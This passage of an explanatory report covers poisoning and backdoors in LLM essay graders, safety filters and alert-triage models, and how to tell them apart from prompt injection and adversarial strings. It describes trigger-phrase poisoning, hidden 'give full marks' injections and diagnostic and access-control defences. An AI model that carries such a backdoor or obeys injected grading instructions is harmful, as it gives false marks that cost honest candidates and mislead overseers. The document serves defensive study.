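The last column of the table shows that three passes of training on new, clean reviews removed the backdoor completely, whatever the original share of poison. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that backdoors in complicated tasks are fragile, because a model loses them when it relearns how to review properly.

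They also trained Llama 3.1 to recommend McDonald's whenever a question mentioned fast food. This backdoor was much harder to remove than the reviewer's, and clean fine-tuning only reduced its success rate from 96% to 73%. However, that fine-tuning used two passes over 200 general-purpose examples, while the reviewer got new examples of its own task. The difference may therefore come from the cleaning data and not from the difficulty of the task. In the school's case, next term's honest essays would be the right sort of data, but the technician trains on the whole folder, which would still contain the sixty planted essays.

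Li and colleagues also ran the McDonald's experiment on larger commercial models by uploading poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Ten examples made GPT-4o-mini name McDonald's in 47% of its answers to triggered questions, and a hundred raised this to 98%. The larger GPT-4o reached 99.85% with two hundred.

These numbers call for some caution. An unpoisoned Llama model already named McDonald's about a third of the time, which is unsurprising for a question about fast food. The appendix also describes a test set of 50 prompts, on which no single run could score 99.85%. Recommending a restaurant is also a much simpler task than grading. The experiment does suggest that a school can't rely on a commercial provider's fine-tuning service to reject poisoned data.

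### Filters, search results and security alerts

A safety filter grades each message to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for Llama Guard, a small filter with about a billion weights, so that a trigger would make it label harmful prompts as safe. Their paper gives three different success rates: 89% in the abstract, 83.9% in the discussion and 82.9% in the table of results.

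The bigger problem is that, according to the same table, the filter passed 45% of the harmful test prompts as safe before it was poisoned, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points. Clean accuracy was 92.7% before and after poisoning, so unlike some of the poisoned judges, this filter would have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a similar attack, which succeeds when the model answers "safe" to a harmful prompt. The largest model in its experiments has 70 billion weights, roughly ten times as many as the judges in *BadJudge*.

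An attacker may also want a filter to reject harmless text. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a method for keeping a safety filter up to date, in which the defender collects new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules), has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the filter on the results. Poisoning 1% of the collected examples made a 12-billion-weight version of Llama Guard reject almost all harmless exam questions in one chosen format, such as multiple choice or HTML. Questions in other formats were mostly unaffected.

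Like the school that saves corrected essays for next term, this method retrains a model on text that outsiders wrote. The equivalent attack on a grader would make it give low marks to every essay laid out in a particular way. The affected students would have a reason to complain, unlike a student who received an undeserved 5.

Tong and colleagues also attacked a search reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and added the rare word to 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages. In a test with 6,980 queries, the passage containing the trigger came first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% without poisoning. A standard measure of search quality fell only from 0.226 to 0.205. This test was far larger than the one with 80 answers, but BERT resembles a modern grader much less than the judges did.

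Models that help make decisions about people would be a closer comparison, but a search of research preprints found no studies of poisoned hiring models. The nearest case is a model that decides which security alerts need a human's attention. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tried to make such a model ignore one user, whom they called Alice. They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them harmless, and added 100 malicious alerts from Alice labeled "benign". They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 90% of the combined set.

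Both poisoned models dismissed every one of Alice's malicious alerts in a separate test. Karlsen and Eilertsen call this "a perfect, reliable backdoor". But the models they trained on clean data also dismissed many of her alerts, 20% for Llama and 71% for Qwen. The poisoned models were also less accurate on the ordinary test, where both scored 82.7%, compared with 96% and 86% for the clean versions.

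The two poisoned models got exactly the same score, which is odd because they are different models. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen had scored 17.3% and had never called one of Alice's alerts benign, which suggests that it was calling everything malicious. That score and the poisoned models' score add up to 100%, as they would if both poisoned models had learned to call everything benign. In that case they had no backdoor, because they treated Alice's alerts like everyone else's. Results for malicious alerts from other users would show whether this happened, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report those separately.

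## Telling a planted trigger from other ways to fool a grader

A teacher at the fictional school might notice that three very weak essays that got a 5 all contain "a Tuesday kind of argument". She adds the phrase to some other bad essays, and their marks go up too. The phrase may be a planted trigger, but people can also fool graders that nobody has poisoned, and the school has to know which problem it has. If the grader is poisoned, someone has tampered with its training, the planted essays may still be in the folder, and there may be other trigger phrases. If it is just easy to fool, the data and the logins may be fine, and the school should look at how it screens essays, what its prompt says and which model it uses.

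### Instructions in the essay

The simplest way to fool an unpoisoned grader is prompt injection, which only requires the student to submit an essay containing text that the model follows as an instruction. The model receives the rubric and the essay as one long text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the essay only as something to grade.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested prompt injection on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five language models did the grading from a rubric, without any fine-tuning. The researchers assumed that a student wouldn't know the questions in advance, so they reused the same added text across questions. They tried three kinds:

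- hand-written instructions to ignore the rubric and give full marks
- instructions that a second language model wrote and then revised over several rounds, keeping whichever version raised the scores most
- 32 made-up examples of graded answers, all with full marks, placed before the student's own answer

On average, the added text raised the score in 56.9% of attempts. Any rise counted as a success, so some may have been small. Results varied widely between models. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the hand-written instructions raised every score, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the dataset. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first two methods worked less than 10% of the time, although the made-up examples worked more often.

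*This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton business school report by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), found less cause for concern in the largest models. The researchers ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. They graded each paper ten times without an injection and ten times under each of six conditions, which varied the injected instruction's length and position. The injections raised the average score by about 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini's scores rose by more than 10 points on the longer papers when the instruction was at the beginning or in the middle. Scores from GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, rose by nearly 20 points on average. The researchers tried only simple instructions, whereas the made-up examples were the most effective method in the other study.

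Essays from a national trial exam in Estonia gave a worse result. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the end of each of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays, telling the grader to give the maximum score. They report the test in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. GPT-4.1 graded nine aspects of each essay separately, for a total of up to 27 marks. Every essay gained at least 2 marks, one gained 16, and the average gain was 6.43. GPT-4.1 had given the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of nearly 18, so if the sample was typical, the added sentence raised scores by about 70% of the marks still available. Karjus and colleagues say this was not a systematic analysis. They tested one model, and the prompt had no protection against injection.

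*When AI Is Fooled* (2025) describes a student who hides the instruction in white text on a white page, where a teacher may not see it. The experiment used 32 real university assignments and six chatbots. When a chatbot graded one assignment at a time, it always gave the grade that the injected instruction specified. When the whole set was submitted together and the instruction specified a top grade, it worked between 9% and 63% of the time, depending on the chatbot.

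The grader's written comments sometimes reveal an injection. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that after a successful attack the comments often mentioned following an updated instruction, and in *When AI Is Fooled* some comments from DeepSeek and Grok didn't match their marks. But Wanjura and colleagues found that the three large models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials. Most of their attacks had little effect, and the longer injection told the model not to mention it, so the results don't really conflict. A comment about new instructions is good evidence of an injection, but the lack of one doesn't rule an injection out.

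### Strings found by search

An attacker can also search for text that happens to raise the mark, even if it means nothing to a human reader. This is poisoning turned around, because the weights θ stay fixed and the attacker changes the added text x:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(\text{essay}+x),\,5\big)$$

The loss ℓ is the same one that fine-tuning reduces.

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for 20-token strings that would make seven open models mark an answer the way the attacker wanted. Four of the five datasets consisted of maths problems. On average, the strings succeeded 15% to 28% of the time, depending on the dataset. A plain sentence telling the grader to pretend that the answer was correct succeeded 38% to 49% of the time.

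These figures probably overstate what a student could do, because the researchers added the text to the grading prompt as a whole, whereas a student controls only the answer. In one test, the plain sentence worked 49% of the time at the end of the prompt and 30% directly after the student's answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues also object that a student in an exam usually can't tailor an attack to each question.

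An older experiment shows that a string can work on many questions, and even on a grader that the attacker didn't use to find it. For *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing trained ten copies of a leading short-answer grader based on BERT, searched for strings that fooled one copy, and tried them on another. The second copy accepted 27% of wrong answers to questions that were new to it, and 50% when "nowhere changes" was added to the start of each answer. A student who got everything wrong could therefore expect to score 50%, enough to pass an exam with that pass mark.

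That result depends on the grader's training data containing no student answers to those questions. When the data included some, the grader accepted 32.5% of wrong answers containing the same string. Many of the answers that benefited also showed vague familiarity with the topic.

Not every string that fooled one copy of the grader fooled the other. "None varies" increased the number of wrong answers the first copy accepted from 101 to 134, but reduced it from 100 to 79 on the second copy, which had the same design and training data. So a phrase can work on one unpoisoned grader and fail on a nearly identical one, which makes it easy to mistake for a planted trigger.

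### Patterns in honest data

Some phrases raise an essay's grade even though nobody has attacked the grader. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, point out that trained models often rely on statistical clues in their data. If a teacher had taught the Tuesday phrase to her best class, dozens of good essays might contain it, and the grader could learn to reward it.

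The size of a phrase's effect is a clue to whether someone planted it. In the toy grader, training on correctly marked essays that contained the phrase barely changed a weak essay's chance of a 5. A real model trains differently, but if a phrase turns almost any bad essay into a 5, that is hard to explain by correctly marked essays alone.

Small changes to an answer can also fool a grader without depending on one particular phrase. Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) inserted ordinary adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers and cut the accuracy of unpoisoned graders by 10 to 22 percentage points. The insertions did not make human graders significantly more suspicious of cheating. In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing asked a university class to look for such weaknesses by hand. The students found that the grader ignored negation and reacted too strongly to keywords and small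 changes in wording.

### Remedies for a gullible grader

If the cause is prompt injection, the school can put a warning in the prompt or screen the essays first. When Li, Filippov and colleagues added warnings, ordinary marks changed by less than 1%, but the attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most of the models. Screening with PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injections, worked better. The made-up grading examples then raised scores in 15% to 23% of attempts, assuming the school can recover the proper mark for every essay that PIGuard flags.

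Another remedy is adversarial training, which adds examples of the trick to the training data with the marks they deserve. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tried it on a medical exam with 71 questions and 36,735 real answers. Their grader finds the most similar answer that a human has already marked and copies its mark if the match is close enough. They generated thousands of fake answers using three tricks and measured how many the grader accepted:

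| Trick | Before | After training on all three tricks | After training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A chatbot's summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| A list mixing right and wrong answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Performance on real answers stayed about the same. The last column shows the more realistic test, because students will invent new tricks. Training on the other two tricks helped a lot against summaries and mixed lists, but not against copied words.

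The school should find the cause before it tries this remedy. Adding correctly marked weak essays that contain the Tuesday phrase would probably also weaken a planted trigger, as the 300 honest essays did in the toy grader. Once the phrase stopped working, the teacher might think the problem was solved, even though the student still had the login and perhaps a second phrase.

### Five tests

The school can narrow down the cause with five tests. The tests follow from the experiments above, but no one has established an error rate for the full set.

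The first step is to read the plain text that the grader receives, including any white or tiny letters. Instructions to the grader in that text suggest prompt injection. The Tuesday phrase contains no instruction, so injection is less likely.

Each test can use the same 50 weak essays in three versions: the original, one with the suspicious phrase added, and one with a different odd phrase of the same length. The third version shows whether any strange addition would change the marks. Both phrases should go where the suspicious phrase appeared in the essays that raised concern, because a planted trigger may work only in one position.

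The technician first grades the essays with the untuned base model, using the normal rubric and prompt. If the phrase also raises marks on that model, the school's training probably didn't cause the problem. She has to use the same base model that the school tuned because the Wharton trials showed that models differ so much.

If the phrase has no effect on the base model, its effect on the live grader came from fine-tuning, though not necessarily from poisoning. The technician can check for poisoning by training new graders from the same base model on data the school trusts, such as a backup of the folder from before the suspicious marks began. One new grader isn't enough, as "none varies" shows, so she should train at least three with different random seeds. If the phrase raises nearly every weak essay to a 5 on the live grader but has no effect on the new ones, poisoning is the most likely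 explanation.

A school without a trusted backup can take the current folder, remove every essay that contains the phrase, and train on the rest. If the effect disappears, those essays caused it, and a teacher can read them to see whether they deserved their marks.

Testing earlier versions of the grader can help show when the phrase began to work. If the phrase raises scores in this term's version but not in last term's, the technician should look at what changed in between. The cause could be new training essays, but it could also be a new base model or a different training setting.

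Next, the technician rewords the phrase. An injected instruction usually still works because the model responds to its meaning. A planted phrase or a string found by search is more likely to fail. However, in Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, one synonym left the attack almost intact and another nearly stopped it, so she should try several versions, from a single changed word to a complete paraphrase.

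Finally, she tries the phrase in essays on unrelated subjects. An instruction to give full marks doesn't depend on the essay's subject, and a planted phrase may not either. If the phrase raises the grade only in essays about one novel, it may be a useful technical term or a quotation that deserves credit there.

| Test | If the phrase still wins marks | If it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | The model is gullible, or its base is poisoned | The effect came from fine-tuning |
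| Several graders trained on trusted data | The model is gullible, or honest essays taught it the pattern | Poisoning is likely |
| Earlier versions of the grader | The cause is older than the latest training | Something changed between the versions |
| Reworded phrase | Prompt injection is likely if the text gives an instruction | The exact words matter, as with a planted phrase or a searched-for string |
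| Unrelated subjects | The effect doesn't depend on the subject | The phrase may deserve marks in one subject, or the trigger may include the topic |

The second test deserves the most weight because it changes only the training data. The last two can't identify poisoning without it.

### Where the tests fail

Topic and style triggers survive rewording. If the trigger is a Biblical style, a paraphrase in the same style will still get a 5, and if it is a particular politician, rewording the sentences around his name won't lower the score. The rewording test then gives the same result as for prompt injection, even though the essay contains no instruction. The technician can test for these triggers by rewriting the essay in plain prose or changing its subject, but an unpoisoned grader may also give higher scores to some styles, so she has to compare the change in score with the change in graders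 trained on trusted data.

The phrase may also be a coincidence. Three suspicious essays could share a style, a topic or a length as well as a few words. If copying the phrase into other weak essays doesn't change their grades, the technician should test the other things the three essays have in common before ruling out a planted trigger.

The comparison can also mislead if somebody planted the trigger in the base model before the school downloaded it. The untuned base model, the graders trained on trusted data and the earlier versions may then all reward the phrase, so the first three tests would miss the planted trigger and suggest that the model is just easy to fool.

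The technician can repeat the second test with a grader built on another developer's base model. If that grader ignores a meaningless phrase that every version of the first grader rewards, she has reason to suspect that the first base model was poisoned. She still can't be sure, because a phrase that somebody found by searching an unpoisoned model might also fail on a different model. The school can stop using the first base model without settling the question, but other people who use it would need to know whether it was poisoned.

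## What secret top marks do to an assessment

If the tests point to a planted trigger, the school also has to work out how the false marks have affected its results. A handful of undeserved 5s will barely change the averages it reports. But teachers, universities and employers use marks to make decisions about individual students, and a false 5 can mislead all of them.

### Validity and reliability

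A teacher who sees a 5 concludes that the student can build an argument and support it with evidence, so she may move him to a harder class. *Validity* is how well a mark supports conclusions like these. *Reliability* is how consistent the marks are, for instance whether a second marker would give the same essay the same mark. Karjus and colleagues describe the two as the central requirements in research on automated scoring.

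Test theory has a precise definition of reliability. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes the mark X that one marker gives an essay as:

X = T + ε

T is the essay's true score, the average mark that a population of markers would give it. The error ε is random, averages zero and is uncorrelated with T. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from T, or σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_ε²). A marker who gives the same essay a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday adds to the error and lowers the reliability.

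A backdoor adds three marks to a weak essay without adding any random error. If the technician submits the same triggered essay ten times, it will probably get a 5 each time. If she checks the grader against a second one trained on the same folder, the second will probably have learned the phrase too, and both will give a 5. Judged by consistency alone, these marks could look very reliable. Uto warns about a milder form of this problem. When markers share a bias, averaging their marks doesn't remove it, and his estimates of the best agreement a grader could reach may then be too high.

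A grader that nobody has poisoned can also give consistent but invalid marks. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on 15,528 school essays marked from 1 to 6. Its marks agreed closely with human marks on 10,356 other essays. When they repeated each test essay in full, the average mark rose by 0.93, and nearly 80% of the essays gained at least one mark. Shuffling the passages lowered the average by only 0.06, although the order of an argument matters to human readers. Longer essays are often better, so a grader can match human marks on ordinary essays while partly rewarding length. The study is preliminary and covers only one model, but it shows that close agreement with human marks doesn't establish that a grader's marks are valid.

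### Twenty scripts in 10,000

Suppose an exam board uses the poisoned grader on 10,000 scripts, and 20 candidates know the Tuesday phrase. Using it raises each of their grades from a 2 to a 5.

The mean mark rises by 20 × 3 / 10,000, or 0.006. Exact agreement with human markers falls by at most 20 / 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. It falls by less if some of the 20 would have received a 1 or a 3 from a human, because the grader already disagreed with the human on those.

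Exact agreement treats a gap of one mark and a gap of three marks the same. Researchers therefore usually report *quadratic weighted kappa*, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size and compares the total with what chance would produce. It has been the standard measure for over two decades, according to Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*. The formula below is equivalent to the one that Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give:

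$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is the share of scripts to which the human gave mark i and the grader gave mark j. E_ij is the share expected to have that pair of marks after a random shuffle of the grader's marks among the scripts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Doewes and colleagues describe a rule for accepting a grader that requires a kappa of at least 0.70.

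Kappa squares the gap between two marks, so a 2 that has become a 5 counts nine times as much as a gap of one mark. Suppose the humans and the untampered grader each give 500 scripts a 0, 1,500 a 1, 3,000 a 2, 3,000 a 3, 1,500 a 4 and 500 a 5. They agree exactly on 6,000 scripts, differ by one mark on 3,600 and differ by two on 400. The squared gaps add up to 3,600 + 4 × 400 = 5,200, or 0.52 per script. If the marks were shuffled at random, the average would be 2.9, so kappa is 1 − 0.52 / 2.9, or 0.821.

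These invented marks are fairly realistic. On a public collection of essays, Uto reports an average kappa of 0.817 for a strong grader and 0.754 between two human markers. He also estimates that a grader that always gave the true score would reach only about 0.93 on average, because the human marks contain errors.

If the humans would have given all 20 candidates a 2, the backdoor's 5s add 20 × 9 = 180 to the total of 5,200. This is the same as 180 extra one-mark disagreements, but it raises the total by only 3.5%. The average for shuffled marks rises slightly, to 2.912, because the extra 5s spread the marks out. Kappa is now 1 − 0.538 / 2.912.

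| Measure | Without tampering | With 20 scripts raised from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark | 2.500 | 2.506 |
| Number of 5s | 500 | 520 |
| Exact agreement with humans | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.821 | 0.815 |

The board probably wouldn't notice any of this. In practice it wouldn't have human marks for all 10,000 scripts. If it had them for a random sample of 500, chance alone could easily move kappa by about 0.03 in either direction, more than five times the effect of the backdoor. About 490 of the 10,000 candidates would have to use the phrase before kappa fell below 0.70.

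Checking the grader against a second one trained on the same folder would not expose the false 5s, and could make the grader look slightly more reliable. If the two differ from each other as often as the first differed from the humans, but both give the 20 scripts a 5, the kappa between them rises from 0.821 to 0.822. This happens because the false 5s add variation on which the two graders agree.

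Kappa has other weaknesses. Doewes and colleagues compare two raters who swap marks on two essays and agree on a third. Kappa is 0.50 if both give the third essay a 3 and 0.78 if both give it a 4, even though the raters agree no more often. Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of another agreement measure, Gwet's AC2. These may describe an ordinary grader better, but any average over all the scripts will hide a change that affects 0.2% of them.

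Texas uses two similar checks before its scoring engine marks a question. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and its scores must be distributed much like theirs. These checks are sensible for ordinary errors, but the board's poisoned grader could pass both even with the 20 triggered scripts included.

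### Who loses

Suppose the board has 500 scholarships for candidates with a 5, and exactly 500 candidates earn that mark honestly. The backdoor gives 20 more candidates a 5, so the board draws lots among 520. An honest candidate's chance of a scholarship falls from 100% to 96%, and on average about 19 honest candidates miss out. They have no way of knowing why there were too many 5s. Honest candidates also lose places if the board reserves its top grade for the best 5%. Ravindran and Choi point out that a single extra mark can affect admissions or scholarships, and the backdoor gave these 20 candidates three extra marks each.

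A false mark can do harm even when students aren't competing for limited places. The Longview News-Journal reported in 2025 that rescoring moved seven students at one Dallas high school from a fail to a pass in English, and that some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. A student who passes because of a secret phrase would also avoid the class, even though he may need it. DeMatthews, a researcher, told The Austin Chronicle that small scoring differences can decide whether a student passes, and even whether a district faces state intervention.

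Universities and employers usually see the grade but not the essay. In the invented exam, the untampered grader is never more than two marks out, so a 5 means that a human would have given the essay at least a 3. After the tampering, a 5 may go to an essay that a human would have given a 2. If people learn that some of the 5s are false, they will also have less trust in the grades of the 500 candidates who got a 5 without the phrase.

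Innocent candidates can also come under suspicion once the board learns the phrase. A search of all 10,000 scripts would find the 20 cheats, but also anyone who wrote the phrase by chance or copied it from a friend without knowing what it did. If one candidate in a thousand did so, about ten innocent candidates would be found, making up a quarter to a third of the total. Some of these might have earned a 5 anyway. The phrase is a good reason for a human to re-mark the script, but the board would need more evidence to accuse someone of cheating, such as messages in which the candidate shared the phrase.

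### Why appeals miss inflated marks

Candidates appeal when they think a mark is too low. The 20 cheats have no reason to appeal, and other candidates don't see their essays. An honest candidate who lost a scholarship in the draw could appeal, but her mark of 5 is correct, so re-marking her essay wouldn't reveal the problem.

Texas received 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024, according to Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Human scorers reviewed the tests, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one in five. This is a case of disputed marking and ordinary error, not poisoning, and none of the reports on it suggests that anyone tampered with the scoring engine.

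None of the scores went down, according to Blaze Media. In 2025 the Longview News-Journal reported that the agency doesn't allow a review to lower a score, which would explain the 2026 result even if reviewers found inflated scores. In Uto's model, errors average zero, so marks that are too generous should roughly balance those that are too harsh. The Texas reviews correct only the harsh ones, so their results can't show how many scores were too high.

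Districts also choose which tests to send, and they have a reason to pick those whose scores look too low, because they pay $50 for each request that doesn't improve the score (Texas Education Agency, *Reporting Events*). Success rates vary widely. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that three of Northside's 60 tests reached a higher performance level, three of Somerset's four scores rose, and 144 of the 597 tests from Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City changed score. These rates depend on how well the districts chose and how accurate the original scores were. Statewide, less than 0.5% of open-ended reading responses changed score, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

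Two other reviews in Texas also look only for marks that are too low. The state automatically rescores essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, but it doesn't do the same for students who have only just reached a level. In 2026, a yearly review of very short typed answers gave about 27,200 students extra credit for answers such as "ferst" instead of "first", according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). No student could lose marks in that review either, and the scoring engine hadn't graded any of the answers.

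None of these reviews can lower a false 5. Such rules are arguably fair, because students might be afraid to appeal if they could lose a pass.

The Texas figures don't show whether computers or people make more mistakes. In cases where a score rose, computers had given the original score 58% of the time and humans 42%. Blaze Media treats these as shares of the errors. However, computers do about three-quarters of the scoring, so 58% is less than their share of the work. This doesn't prove that they are more accurate, since Texas sends unusual and borderline responses to humans, and the districts chose which scores to dispute. Ruling in 2025 against districts that had sued over the tests, Texas judge Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the computer and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

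Two people mark each Estonian school-leaving essay without seeing the other's mark, and a third reviews it if their marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third review in 2023, and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. An essay given a 2 by one marker and a 5 by the other would go to a third review. Second marking can therefore catch marks that are too high as well as too low, including inflated marks that nobody appeals, as long as the second marker doesn't have the same backdoor.

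### Human markers can be bribed or biased too

It would be unfair to compare a poisoned grader with perfect human marking. A human marker can take a bribe, favour a student she recognises, or mark down opinions she dislikes. Even honest markers are inconsistent. In Estonia, 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 raised the score, even though at least two people had already marked each essay.

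But bribery is harder to scale. If 50 people share the 10,000 scripts, each marks 200. If the board hides the candidates' names and hands out the scripts at random, a candidate who has bribed one marker has only a 2% chance of getting that marker. The Tuesday phrase works on any script the grader marks, and candidates can share it for free. It may work again next year if nobody removes the planted essays.

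For many schools, biased marking is likely to be a bigger problem than poisoning, because it can affect far more people than a phrase known to 20 candidates. If most markers are harsh on a particular dialect, thousands of students may lose marks, and a grader trained on those marks will probably learn to be harsh too. However, a board that suspects such a bias can look for it by having other markers re-mark a sample from each group. This may be harder to do for a secret phrase, because the candidates who know it may have nothing else in common that the board records.

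A backdoor is also easier to keep secret than a bribe. At least two people know about a bribe, and the payment may leave a record. One person can poison a grader, even if the staff who run it are honest.

A false mark is harder to trace at first when a model does the grading. If an exam board records who marked each script, investigators can use one suspicious mark to identify the marker and check the other scripts she marked. With a model grader, the same model marked every script, and the evidence may be in a training folder that several people can edit.

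Once the board knows the phrase, though, it can trace the false marks much more easily than in a bribery case. It can find every script that contains the phrase, delete the phrase, run the grader again and see how many marks the phrase had added. A corrupt marker can't re-mark scripts exactly as she would have without the bribe. The check on the grader works only if the board has kept the scripts and the version of the model that marked them.

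## Controlling who can change the grader

The student in the school example needed only one staff login, because nobody else had to approve the sixty essays before the technician trained on them. If the school requires a second person's approval, it can stop the attack without learning the trigger phrase.

Schools already keep some records secret, such as medical notes, but a training folder also needs *integrity*, which means that nobody has altered it without permission. In a post for the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, Banerjee argues that integrity is in some ways harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software, because poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. So a folder of old essays can need as much protection as the gradebook, even if nothing in it is confidential.

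### Six routes

| Route | Who usually has access | What they could change | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on training essays | Teachers and hired markers | The marks, but not the text | A second marker who can't see the first mark |
| Corrections to live marks | Any teacher who can overrule the grader | Marks, and sometimes the text too | A waiting list, with approval by someone else |
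| Stored dataset | Technicians, IT staff, anyone who can write to the folder | Any text and any mark | Read-only storage and a signed hash |
| Fine-tuning account or key | The technician, and any program that holds the key | The data, the settings and the finished model | Multi-factor login, short-lived keys, release by another person |
| Downloaded model or adapter | The publisher, and anyone who can replace the file | Anything the model does | A fixed version from a known publisher, checked at every start |
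| Prompt and rubric | Exam staff, sometimes the vendor | How the grader treats every essay | Saved versions and a second person's approval |

Keeping control of the marks separate from control of the essay text is useful, because attacks that changed only the inputs almost completely failed in *BadJudge*. But a marker acting alone can still do harm by rewarding something that already appears in the essays, such as a political opinion.

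Suppose ten markers each mark 500 of the school's 5,000 training essays. One dishonest marker could give false 5s to sixty essays, or 12% of her share. An honest second marker would disagree with most of those marks. If she has one accomplice among the other nine markers, and the school assigns second markers at random, the accomplice will see only about seven of the sixty essays.

Corrections were the biggest weakness at the school, because a teacher's account could add whole essays. A correction needs only a script number and a new mark, since the system can copy the essay from the live records. If corrections were limited to those two things, someone with a stolen login couldn't add a new essay. The student would then have to get the phrase into coursework that real students had submitted.

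Staff can read the prompt and rubric, but somebody could add a line on the morning of the exam and delete it that afternoon. The school needs every saved version, with the time and the editor's name.

### Logins and keys

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the permissions the job requires. Teachers need to propose corrections but not open the training folder. The training program needs to read the folder but not write to it. The same limits then apply to anyone who steals one of these logins.

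*Multi-factor login* requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone or a small physical key. The Bulgarian teenagers who watched their physics teacher type her password would also have needed her phone. A second factor might also have stopped the intruder who used a compromised login at ETS. But thieves can trick people into giving them phone codes, so physical keys are better protection because they work only with the genuine site.

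The website also has to enforce the second factor, and the marking portal of India's national school board, the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), may not have done so. Nisarga Adhikary, the teenage researcher who reported the portal's flaws, gave NDTV a recording that showed a master password in the website's code. With this password and a real examiner's user ID, an intruder could have logged in as that examiner and perhaps changed the marks she had given. The portal also used one-time codes, but in Adhikary's demonstration the code seemed to be filled in automatically, as if the server had sent it to the browser instead of the examiner's phone. He claimed that users could also change a password without entering the old one.

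NDTV checked some of these claims. An archived copy of the site from 3 March 2026 didn't contain the master password, which suggests that someone had removed it by then. Training videos show ordinary users typing in the codes, so the bypass may have worked only with the master password. It is unclear whether anyone could change marks outside the official marking period.

Adhikary reported the flaws to India's computer emergency team in February and received only an acknowledgement before he published them in May, according to the Daily Tribune. Coempt, the company that ran the portal, says he entered a test server, not the main system, and that no student data was compromised, according to *Coempt Breaks Silence on CBSE-OSM Row, Says Records Open for Scrutiny* (2026). But a member of the expert panel that examined the portal, quoted anonymously by Asianet Newsable, said Adhikary had downloaded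 some data and then deleted it. The panel member had seen no evidence that anyone leaked or misused records.

People marked the exams at CBSE, so this case is evidence about access, not poisoning. But an exam board that trains a grader would rely on the same kind of login to protect its training marks.

An intruder may not need a login. Intruders were in some of the systems of Turnitin, whose products check student work for plagiarism, between 1 October and 23 November 2026. They exploited flaws in the application, according to Caren (2026), in *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026*. Caren says that the incident did not affect Gradescope or ExamSoft, two of the company's grading and exam products, but did affect systems behind Feedback Studio, which teachers use to comment on work and mark it. He had no indication that the intruders had reached student papers,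 and he mentions no altered marks. The investigation was still under way when he wrote.

Multi-factor login does little to protect against flaws like these. The school can limit the damage by giving the website where students submit essays no permission to write to the training data.

Password resets need the same protection as logins. Intruders at the College Board, which runs the SAT, could start resets for some users, according to The Straits Times' *Cyberattack on SAT administrator College Board exposed user data, organisation says*. The College Board found no evidence of improper access to test scores. At a school, a reset on an account that can approve training data should require the second factor and alert another staff member.

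Programs can't read codes from a phone, so they usually log in with a key, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the key to a fine-tuning account may be able to start training jobs until somebody cancels the key. A short-lived key expires after perhaps an hour, so a copy in an old email is useless.

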